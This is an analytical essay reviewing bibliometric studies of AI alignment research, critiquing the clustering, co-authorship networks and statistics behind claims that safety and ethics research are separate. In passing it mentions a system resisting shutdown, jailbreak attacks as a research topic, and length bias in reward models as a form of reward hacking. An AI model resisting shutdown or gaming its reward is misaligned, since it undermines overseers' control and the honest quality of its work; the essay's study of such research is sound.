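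They used the language model SPECTER to turn each article's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. They then grouped the articles with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. They chose five groups because adding more barely improved the fit, though they acknowledge that this choice was partly subjective. To name the groups, they looked at the most prolific authors and skimmed the articles.

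| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific authors | Mostly found on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Levine, Abbeel, Dragan | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Hubinger | arXiv |
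| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions about advanced AI | Kokotajlo, Dafoe, Worley | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Finding out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, 356 more than the two sources supplied. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

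The name "value alignment" is misleading. Finding out what people prefer is part of preference alignment, while preventing a system from acting against those preferences is close to objective alignment. The cluster's description does not include the question of whose values an AI system should respect, and "ethical dimensions" are part of the governance cluster. The collection contains very little ethics-oriented literature, because Kirchner and colleagues gathered it from the forums and bibliographies of people who worry about advanced AI, but a reader could wrongly infer from the label that such literature makes up a fifth of alignment research. Preference alignment doesn't have its own cluster either. The InstructGPT paper would seem to belong under tool alignment because it is about language models, but it is also about learning human preferences.

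Between 2017 and 2022, output grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. Some of the increase came from the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. On arXiv, the number of articles seemed to fall after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their sources were out of date, because several of the bibliographies dated from 2020 or earlier. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from the non-alignment preprints that those cited, ran it on arXiv's main AI section, and added the 4,621 articles that scored above 75%. With these included, output rose as fast on arXiv as on the forum.

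I would put less weight on the arXiv trend than on the forum's.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, which means it would rank a randomly chosen alignment preprint above a randomly chosen preprint from the others about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter this imprecise lets through many irrelevant papers, and their number will rise as AI research grows.

Kirchner and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion about separation in a forum post about the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. They wrote that alignment foundations contained most of the field's seminal work and involved relatively few people, but remained "largely disconnected" from agent alignment and tool alignment. The evidence for the disconnection is a gap between groups of articles on a plot of textual similarity. But most work on foundations appears on the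 forum and most applied work on arXiv, and the post lists formatting differences between the two as a source of bias. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing the opening paragraphs of blog posts with academic abstracts. The gap also shrank when they added the extra arXiv articles, some of which fell between foundations and agent alignment.

More recent figures suggest that theory has become a very small part of the safety research published at conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, its most theoretical category, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The early shares are based on few papers, and counting papers from venues such as NeurIPS and ICML misses theory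 that researchers post on the Alignment Forum. Even so, foundations, the largest cluster in the 2022 map, would probably be much smaller in a map made today.

### Who writes with whom

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a forum post by a group of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students picked the papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, starting from landmark works and checking their list against four reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

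The author network links everyone who has written a paper together, but gives less weight to links from papers with many authors. For example, each pair of authors on a ten-author paper gets a third of the weight of a pair who wrote a paper by themselves. In the institution network, a link is stronger if more people from both sides took part.

In both networks, most members belong to a single connected component, which includes more than 95% of authors and 95.6% of institutions. Chains of joint papers therefore link almost any institution to almost any other. This level of connection is easy to reach, however, because one joint paper is enough to connect an institution and the average paper in the collection had at least nine authors. The post also includes no comparison with a randomised network.

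The students also report an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity measures whether links tend to join nodes of the same type, here apparently universities, companies and non-profits. It would be 1 if every link joined two nodes of the same type, and about zero if type made no difference. The students say the low figure supports their view that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. They compare AI safety to a trading zone, where different sectors exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence. The figure alone can't establish that AI safety is a trading zone, because a fully unified field would also score close to zero.

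Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower on eigenvector centrality, which measures how strongly an institution is linked to other well-connected institutions. Universities ranked highest on that measure. The students conclude that the large laboratories are relatively insular.

Most of the credit for connecting the network has gone to researchers with several affiliations, many of whom moved between universities and companies mid-career. They made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain between two others. Part of this overrepresentation follows from how the measure works. Someone with only one paper in the collection can never lie on such a chain, because all of that person's co-authors are directly linked to each other. A change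 of employer is also visible only for authors with at least two papers. Prolific authors are therefore more likely to have both high betweenness and several affiliations, whether or not moving jobs made them better connected. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers.

Readers of the post mostly objected to the choice of papers. One commenter thought 200 was far too few and pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes take mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their universities as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another commenter noted that the collection reflects what a few communities treat as canon, and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has around 5,000 citations.

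The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, which was why they had asked for feedback. They agreed to check how they had recorded fellowships and said they planned to compare their results with a larger, less selective collection. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the picture of such a fragmented field. They had also considered citations, but could not find a convincing way to adjust for the age of papers in such a fast-moving field. Like Roytburg and Miller in *Mind the Gap!*, they also thought the meaning of a citation was more ambiguous than that of co-authorship.

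The objection about the canon matters a great deal because the method could easily miss the groups that would make the field look divided. Papers that everyone regards as important tend to come from well-known people, who tend to know one another. An isolated group of safety researchers would be unlikely to get onto four reading lists.

### Is reward learning safety research or mainstream machine learning?

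Neither the citation map nor the text map has a group that corresponds to objective alignment. Both separate conceptual writing about advanced AI from most of the applied work. In CSET's map, the conceptual writing shares a cluster with popular books about the future, and in the map by Kirchner and colleagues it dominates the alignment foundations cluster. This agreement is encouraging because the two collections are so different, but the methods are not entirely independent, since SPECTER learned from citations as well as text. The well-connected network of authors doesn't contradict this finding, because the students did not sort their papers by topic and the same people may be writing about several topics.

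On both maps, reward learning was closer to mainstream machine learning than to the rest of safety research, at least until early 2022. In CSET's clusters, it falls firmly within robotics. In the text map, the nearest equivalent is agent alignment, whose most prolific authors included Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Each had also co-written one of the three most cited works in CSET's reward-learning clusters, on inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

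But Russell also helped bring the alignment problem to public attention, and Christiano, among the most prolific authors on both tool alignment and value alignment, helped write the InstructGPT paper. Toner and Acharya likewise knew of researchers who worked on reward learning because they worried about giving machines the wrong goals. Reward learning seems to have been a mainstream subject that strongly interested some safety researchers.

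The 707 alignment preprints studied by Kirchner and colleagues cited 1,679 others that they did not class as alignment research, so alignment researchers were reading work from outside the field. Kirchner and colleagues did not count how often the outside work cited alignment research, so it is harder to say whether the interest was mutual.

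## How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

The most detailed measurement comes from Roytburg and Miller, who studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The division is real, but that figure probably overstates it, and the study offers little evidence that the connection between the two groups depends on a handful of people.

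Roytburg and Miller released the study as a preprint in December 2025. *Mind the Gap!* appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The later version has the same main results, but its abstract no longer includes the finding that removing a few authors makes the groups more segregated. It links to the code and the filtered data but leaves out the appendices, which contained the keyword lists, the filter tests and a table of distances between authors. Anyone checking the results therefore needs both versions.

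### How did they choose and label the papers?

The initial dataset contained all 102,329 papers in the proceedings. Four of the venues cover machine learning, five cover natural language processing (NLP), and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI.

Roytburg and Miller first kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, drawn from surveys of each field. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to judge from each remaining paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

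| Venues | Collected | Matched a keyword | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS) | 48,122 | 4,054 | 2,825 |
| NLP (ACL and related conferences) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| AI ethics (AIES, FAccT) | 1,473 | 1,403 | 1,349 |
| Trustworthy machine learning (SaTML) | 130 | 115 | 112 |

The study includes two ethics conferences, which supply about a fifth of its papers. Safety has no equivalent, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that its newest research often appears in preprints and blogs. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed, because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice, and because searching all of arXiv was not feasible. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusion means that the study's "safety researchers" are mostly people who publish at general machine learning and NLP conferences. People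 who write about advanced AI mainly on the Alignment Forum are largely missing. Including them might well widen the gap, since they seem less likely than conference authors to have written with ethics researchers, but we cannot tell from this study.

Some of the division between safety and ethics could be a division between conferences. FAccT attracts lawyers and social scientists who would rarely write a NeurIPS paper on any subject. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels only among authors who publish at the same conferences would help separate the effect of research field from the effect of conference.

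Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. They then combined the scores of each author's papers and labelled authors the same way.

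| Label | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The author network includes only the 4,564 people in the last column, because the full network was too sparse to analyse. A second network links papers that share an author.

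### How reliable are the labels?

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones. The keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. They also wrongly flagged many papers, at a rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller needed a language model as a second filter.

Those rates are hard to reconcile with the main results. If 56% of unrelated papers contained an ethics keyword, more than half of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the first filter, but only 13% did. If the false alarms were instead mostly safety papers that contained ethics terms and ethics papers that contained safety terms, far more than 9.5% of the papers in the study should have been mixed. Perhaps the test matched keywords more loosely than the study did.

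Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions on papers from ACL, NeurIPS and ICML. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, which is good. They agreed with each other on 111. The preprint reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If each person had accepted half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

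The larger problem is that this test checks only whether a paper belongs in the study. The measure of separation depends on each paper's label as safety or ethics, which comes from counting keywords. Some keywords are ambiguous. For example, a paper that uses "AI transparency", which is on the safety list, could also match "transparency" on the ethics list. Random labeling errors of this sort would make the two groups look closer than they are.

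### Which side is preference tuning on?

The safety list includes "human feedback", under the heading of control strategies and safeguards, so any paper that spells out "reinforcement learning from human feedback" matches a safety keyword. The published lists contain no term for preferences, so a paper on DPO that mentioned only "preference data" would need to match some other keyword to be included. The instructions to the language model also favor classifying such work as safety, since their example of a safety paper is a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content.

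So when the study includes preference tuning at all, it mostly counts it as safety research. It puts someone who improves chatbots with human ratings in the same group as someone who studies how an AI system might resist being shut down, even if neither has read the other's work. The 83.1% figure therefore cannot show whether preference alignment and objective alignment are separate.

The ethics group does not match value alignment very well either. It covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, job losses and much else. The safety list includes "value misalignment", and the instructions to the language model put "value alignment" under safety, so a paper about whose values a chatbot should follow could easily get a mixed label or even a safety one.

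*AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) instead treated AI ethics, fairness and privacy as subfields of AI safety when searching for papers, alongside reward hacking and safe exploration. Under that definition, the division Roytburg and Miller found would be inside AI safety. They acknowledge that a different taxonomy could give different results.

### What does 83.1% mean?

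In the author network, 83.1% of links joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for links involving ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the two groups counts against each group's figure but only once in the total.

We can use this to reconstruct the network with calculations that are not in the paper but use only its published figures. Out of every 100 links, about 47 must join two safety researchers, 36 two ethics researchers, and 17 one of each. Safety's own rate is therefore 47 out of the 64 links that include a safety researcher, and the rate for ethics is 36 out of the 53 that include an ethics researcher. Without rounding, these numbers reproduce the 83.1% exactly. The same method reproduces the overall figure for the paper network, and the figures after each round of removing authors,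 to within rounding error.

This only works if the calculation used just two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. It is unclear how the calculation treated them.

Roytburg and Miller can't have left out the mixed authors. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers, and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so no one in one group can have written a paper with anyone in the other. Without the mixed authors, there would be no links between the groups, and the figure would be 100%.

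The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right under its own definitions. The researchers must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, perhaps the nearer one, or used a looser definition of "pure" than the one they describe. The published code should show what they did. Until somebody checks, it is safer to take the figure to mean that people who work mainly on one subject write mainly with others who do the same.

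#### Comparing it with chance

Roytburg and Miller report that homophily is significantly higher than in both of their null models, but don't give the values for the random networks. We can make a rough estimate from the reconstruction, in which safety researchers hold about 55% of all link ends and ethics researchers 45%. If we joined these ends at random, about 51% of links would connect researchers in the same community (0.55² + 0.45²). The actual share is 32 percentage points higher.

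Given the groups' sizes, we would expect about 49 in every 100 links to connect the two groups by chance. The actual figure is 17, so the ratio of observed to expected links is 0.34. This indicates clear separation, but ordinary specialisation could produce a ratio of 0.5, and two groups with almost no links between them would have a ratio close to zero.

Even the 51% baseline is too low, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also moves both of their scores towards safety. Co-authors would therefore tend to have matching labels even if nobody cared which field their collaborators came from.

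Suppose, for example, that everyone writes two papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and that we label people with one of each by tossing a coin. Take two people who have written one safety paper together. Each has a 75% chance of being labelled a safety researcher (50% from writing a second safety paper, and 25% from writing an ethics paper and then getting the safety label in the coin toss). The chance that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, even though they chose their subjects and collaborators at random. People who have written several papers together would match even more often.

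Neither null model accounts for this, because shuffling the authors' labels and rewiring the links both break the connection between a label and the papers behind it. A better null model would shuffle the labels among the papers, keep the real author lists, and recalculate every author's label. I expect this to explain a fair part of the 32 points, though the example is too simple to show how much.

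#### The paper network

The network of papers avoids the problem, because a paper's label comes from its keywords and its links come from its authors. It shows whether people who write about one subject also write about the other, which is a slightly different question. Homophily in this network was 71.2% overall, 46.5% for safety papers and 61.6% for ethics papers.

The same reconstruction gives a chance level of about 52% for the overall figure, so the excess over chance is 19 points instead of 32. About 29% of links join a safety paper to an ethics paper, compared with 48% expected by chance, a ratio of 0.60. This is consistent with fairly ordinary specialisation.

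Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to interdisciplinary authors. Someone who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers creates a direct link between the two papers, even if those collaborators never meet. This is surely part of the explanation, but the paper network also gives prolific authors much more weight. A person with 20 papers creates 190 links, compared with one link for a person with two papers. The network's 71.2% may therefore mostly reflect the habits of a few very productive people.

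The pattern is similar for individual authors. Of these, 51% are mixed, compared with about 59% if every author had two papers drawn at random from the collection. Researchers therefore stick to one side more than chance predicts. The true gap is larger than eight points, because many of them have written more than two papers and so had more chances to be mixed. But one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% figure doesn't show that half of these researchers work seriously on both subjects.

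### Do a few people hold the two groups together?

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between safety and ethics as a "hub-and-spoke" system that depends on a few central people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two groups. However, randomly shuffling the group labels only lowers that figure to 52.9%.

The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the chains. This seems to be the source of the claim in both abstracts that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging links, although the table behind it counts authors. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so the division between the two fields accounts for only 1.7 percentage points of the 88.1%.

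Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see whether the connection was fragile. The table shows the percentage of chains that still ran through the top authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links | Top 5%: real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
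| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

The paper treats the fall to 0.0% as evidence of extreme fragility. A Substack post by bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, goes further, reporting that removing the top 1% of bridge authors reduces connectivity between the communities to zero.

The table does not show that safety and ethics researchers lost contact once the best-connected authors were removed. It measures what share of the chains pass through the top authors, and a chain cannot pass through someone who is no longer in the network. The zeros suggest that the "top 1%" is the same list of roughly 46 people throughout, though the paper doesn't say so. If so, removing 100 of the best-connected authors removes more or less all of them, and the remaining chains run through other people. To show that the two groups had lost contact, Roytburg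 and Miller would have to report how many pairs of researchers were still connected after the removals, which the table does not include.

Both null models also fall to 0.0%, so the drop would happen even if the labels meant nothing. The paper claims that the decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but its figures for the top 5% show the opposite. Removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

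The homophily figures are better evidence of the importance of well-connected authors. Removing 400 authors raises homophily in the author network from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the proportion of links that cross between the groups falls from about 17% to 9%. This suggests that prominent researchers are more likely than others to work across the divide.

But some of the rise probably comes from how Roytburg and Miller label authors. One paper makes up half the record of an author with two papers, so it affects their score much more than it would for an author with 20. Removing prolific authors therefore leaves authors whose labels depend heavily on the papers they share. In the paper network, which doesn't have this problem, overall homophily rises only from 71.2% to 74.7%.

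Roytburg and Miller also point out that homophily among safety papers rises from 46.5% to 62.0% as the best-connected papers are removed. They conclude that safety's connections to other work depend on a few hub papers. But the removals also increase safety papers' share of link ends from about 39% to 54%, by the same reconstruction as before. A group that makes up more of the network will have more links to itself by chance. This alone would raise safety's homophily by about 12 points, leaving only about three points that the loss of hub papers could explain.

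### How far apart are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller also measure how many steps separate two researchers through shared papers. In the simplest version, co-authors are one step apart. In a weighted version, the distance shrinks as they write more papers together, so two people with four joint papers are a quarter of a step apart. Roytburg and Miller report that chains between safety and ethics researchers tend to be longer than chains within either group. For example, 80% of the connected safety pairs are within a weighted distance of 6.0, but the distance needed to include 80% of the pairs across the two groups is longer.

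Their main result here is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffle the labels. On its own, this sounds like good evidence that the groups are hard to connect. The preprint's appendix makes it look much weaker:

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Average of the two | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
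| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

A safety researcher is more likely to reach an ethics researcher within five steps than another ethics researcher is, and the same is true within seven steps. If a figure below 21.5% proved that two groups were separate, ethics researchers would also be separate from each other.

The figure for shuffled labels is higher than the two groups alone would produce. Shuffling gives every kind of pair the same expected value, which is the average for the whole network. If the network contained only the two groups, that average would be the mean of the table's three figures for five steps, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. Pure ethics authors make up 22% of the network, so safety researchers can make up at most 78%. Even at 78%, the average would be only 20.9%.

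The likely explanation is that this test, unlike the homophily calculation, kept mixed authors as a third group, and that mixed authors are better connected than specialists. People with more papers have more co-authors and are also more likely to have a mixed label. Shuffling would then give safety and ethics labels to some of these well-connected people, so much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% would reflect the difference between specialists and everyone else.

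It is fairer to compare pairs across the groups with pairs within them. Cross-group pairs are 2.4 percentage points less likely to be connected within five steps and 1.0 point less likely within seven, though the second difference is not statistically significant. Part of this small gap follows from the definitions. If the groups contain only pure authors, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher can never be one step apart, whereas two safety researchers can.

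### Why measure co-authorship instead of citations?

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship for three reasons. They argue that writing a paper together is the most direct evidence of collaboration and engagement, that AI researchers collaborate enough to produce dense networks, and that citations are noisy, directional and an imperfect guide to how people receive a work.

The argument about engagement is sound, because someone who spends months writing a paper with a colleague engages with that colleague's ideas far more than someone who adds a reference in a related-work section.

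The argument about density is weaker. It relies on the collection having 3.2 distinct authors per paper, a ratio that can be high because teams are large or because few people appear more than once. Here 78% of authors appear only once, so Roytburg and Miller had to drop them to get a usable network.

Citations are noisy, but they are more useful than co-authorship for studying who reads whom because they have a direction. A joint paper links both researchers equally, so it can't show whether one field pays more attention to the other.

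Co-authorship was therefore a reasonable choice for studying collaboration, and the paper's limitations section describes the results as social and institutional separation, not "a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination". But elsewhere the paper describes the *intellectual exchange* between safety and ethics as tenuous and dependent on a few people, although it never measured that exchange.

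The paper also concludes that the barriers are more social than intellectual, because the two groups' themes overlap significantly. It offers little evidence of this overlap beyond a plot of papers clustered by text similarity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide better support. They used topic models and hand-coding to compare 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They also found that the ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from what AI systems may be able to do.

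At least one later paper has mistaken the study for an analysis of citations. Jha and colleagues say it investigated "citation patterns" and twice report that it found high "citation homophily" in both communities, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations. Jha and colleagues also equate the study's safety group with Takeover Avoidance, which is too narrow because the group includes work on human feedback, interpretability and robustness.

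They cite the study partly to support their recommendation that major conferences use different reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. That recommendation is still fairly well supported after the correction, because people who write papers together probably share expertise, which is what a conference needs from its reviewers. The claim that safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side may also be true, but supporting it requires a citation count, which this study does not contain.

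## Where does preference tuning sit within NLP research on alignment?

Roytburg and Miller counted most preference tuning as safety research, so their network cannot show how it relates to other work on alignment. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, a literature review in natural language processing, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) sorted 281 papers on "sociotechnical" alignment, by which they mean making AI behave in socially desirable ways. The largest group, with 75 papers (27%), was on learning and optimising preferences, while objective alignment hardly appeared. Preference tuning also turned up in most of the other groups, because researchers use it as a tool for purposes such as safety and personalisation.

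### From 37,260 entries to 281 papers

Dönmez and Falenska searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of NLP papers, for work published between 2022 and 5 August 2025. They narrowed the results in three stages:

1. They kept papers that matched at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. This left 1,089 papers.
2. They clustered the abstracts with BERTopic and dropped ten clusters on other subjects, such as medicine, code generation and machine translation. This left 790.
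3. Three master's students in computational linguistics read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment. Of these, 206 were purely technical and 291 had a social side. Ten of the 291 dealt with more than text, and dropping them left 281.

The main text gives 37,260 abstracts as the starting point. According to the appendix, 37,260 is the number of entries, and only 34,135 of them had an English abstract.

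The keywords favour preference tuning. An abstract containing "reinforcement learning from human feedback" matches two of them, while a paper on stopping harmful answers might match only "alignment", and the search would then miss it.

The third stage has the opposite effect. A paper that proposes a faster version of DPO is about alignment, but an annotator would probably call it purely technical and leave it out. Among the 1,089 papers, the largest topic BERTopic found, with 211 papers, covered preference optimisation, RLHF, DPO and reward modelling. The final preference groups contain only 75 papers. The two figures come from different clustering methods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it seems likely that more than half of the preference-tuning papers were filtered out.

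Separating technical from social papers also required judgement. The annotators practised on 100 papers in two rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Their average kappa for whether a paper had a social side rose from 0.57 to 0.73, although one pair reached only 0.59. They then labelled the remaining papers individually. A different team could easily have kept more or fewer papers on preference tuning, so the 27% describes this collection, not NLP as a whole.

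### Ten clusters

Dönmez and Falenska used a second clustering method to sort the 281 abstracts by subject. They first turned each abstract into a row of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase. Under the weighting they used, called TF-IDF, a term's number rises with how often it appears in that abstract and falls with how many other abstracts contain it, so "jailbreak" counts for much more than a common word like "model".

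They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which finds two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to the original one:

X ≈ W × H

X has a row for each abstract and a column for each of up to 4,000 terms. W contains the weight of each of the ten topics in each abstract, and H contains the weight of each term in each topic. No weight can be negative, so NMF can only represent an abstract by adding topics together, which makes the topics fairly easy to interpret. Each paper went to the topic with the highest weight in its row of W. A paper with weights of 0.5 for preference optimisation and 0.4 for safety would count only as preference optimisation.

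| Group | Cluster | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences (75) | RLHF, reward modelling and learning from human feedback | 39 |
| | Preference data, preference optimisation and ranking of responses | 36 |
| Values, morals and culture (66) | Theories, datasets and principles of value | 28 |
| | Moral beliefs and moral psychology | 22 |
| | Cultural alignment | 16 |
| Bias (45) | Bias, veracity and stereotyping | 45 |
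| Safety (32) | Jailbreaks, red-teaming and harmful behaviour | 32 |
| Other (63) | Personalisation and user modelling | 25 |
| | Multilingual tuning and transfer between languages | 21 |
| | Factuality and consistency in dialogue | 17 |

The table mixes aims, such as safety and factuality, with methods, such as RLHF. A paper that uses RLHF to make a model safer could go under either safety or RLHF.

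The titles in the corpus suggest that papers outside the two preference clusters quite often involve preference tuning. *PKU-SafeRLHF* is in the safety cluster, *Context-DPO* is in the factuality cluster, and *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* is in the multilingual one. The personalisation cluster contains a paper on "improving personalization in preference tuning". In all, at least a dozen of these papers have titles that refer to preference tuning or its methods. Preference tuning is therefore both a subject of its own and a common tool in the rest of this literature.

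The exception is research on values, morals and culture, where none of the 66 titles in the three clusters mentions RLHF, DPO or preference optimisation. In many of these papers, researchers measure what a model already does by comparing its answers with surveys of human values, asking it to judge moral dilemmas, or checking how closely it matches the responses of people from a particular culture. This work doesn't require training a model on preferences, which fits the idea that preference alignment and value alignment are separate pursuits.

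However, the method creates part of this gap. NMF groups papers by their words, so a paper on values that discussed preference optimisation at length would tend to end up in a preference cluster. This happened to *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, to a study of bias against African American language in reward models, and to a review of how researchers use feedback to teach models "subjective human preferences and values". All three address concerns typical of value alignment.

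Text clusters also cannot show which researchers read each other's work. In other fields, they only partly agree with citation communities, and Dönmez and Falenska did not measure citations. A paper on moral dilemmas may well cite InstructGPT and DPO without mentioning either in its abstract. The corpus and its code are public, so someone could add citation data and check whether the clusters match citation communities.

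### "Safety" and "values" change meaning between papers

The annotators also recorded each paper's target behaviour. They could write their own labels and give a paper more than one. The most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers (about a quarter of the corpus) because the abstracts did not make the target clear.

Many of those 69 are probably about preference tuning. Saying that a model should match human preferences specifies whose judgement counts, but not what the model should do. Dönmez and Falenska describe the papers in the preference clusters as mostly not tied to any particular domain, and "preference" does not appear among the annotators' labels.

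The other labels often disagree with the clusters:

| Subject | Uses of the hand label | Papers in the automatic cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Personalisation | 31 | 25 |
| Morals and ethics | 26 | 22 |
| Factuality | 22 | 17 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |

Since the safety cluster has only 32 papers, at least 30 of the papers labelled "safety" must be in other clusters. This could partly be because a paper can have several labels but only one cluster. But that can't explain the last two rows, where the cluster has more papers than the label. At least 26 papers in the bias cluster have no bias label, and at least 13 in the value cluster have no value label. Some of these have related labels instead, such as "political" or "demographics", and the bias cluster also covers a broader subject than the bias label.

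Inconsistent vocabulary accounts for some of the rest. The annotators reported that papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness" in very different ways. "Safety" sometimes means refusing to give dangerous instructions, and sometimes extends to bias and ethics. "Values" can mean answers to a psychological survey, a ranked set of rules, or a direction in a model's internal representations. The value cluster even includes a paper on why readers disagree about AI-generated creative writing.

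Dönmez and Falenska read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture closely to see how they defined their terms. They give no totals, but by our count of the papers they cite as examples, 24 are grounded in an established theory, such as Schwartz's theory of basic human values, 34 define their terms only loosely, and eight fall in between. Half of the papers on morals are well grounded, but only a quarter of the papers on values are. This may be because researchers who study morals can borrow ready-made questionnaires from moral psychology. Value research has such questionnaires too, but "value" is also an everyday word that people use without having any theory in mind.

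This makes keywords a poor way to separate preference alignment from value alignment. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who have measured only preferences not claim to have captured "human values" unless they can justify that step. Newer work still blurs the two terms. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the name "General Alignment" for training with RLHF or DPO, and define it as an attempt to align models with broadly shared human values. They criticise that approach for reducing conflicting values to a single score. Because their paper covers both preference tuning and values, a keyword search could put it in either category.

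### Is objective alignment there at all?

None of the annotators' 25 original labels and none of the ten clusters concerns whether a capable system pursues the goals its designers intended. No title in the corpus mentions deception, goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking or oversight.

The safety cluster is mainly about misuse. Of its 32 titles, 11 contain some form of the word "jailbreak", meaning a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Most of the other papers propose different attacks, defences against them, or ways to make a model's answers less harmful. The threat in this research usually comes from a user with bad intentions, whereas in objective alignment it comes from the system itself.

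At least three papers in the RLHF cluster study length bias, a form of reward hacking that objective alignment researchers would recognise. Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so a language model can earn more reward by padding its answers without improving them. The titles describe this as a "bias" in the training method, and the clustering puts the papers with preference tuning. Research on preference tuning and on objective alignment may therefore have more in common than the difference in vocabulary suggests, at least on this problem.

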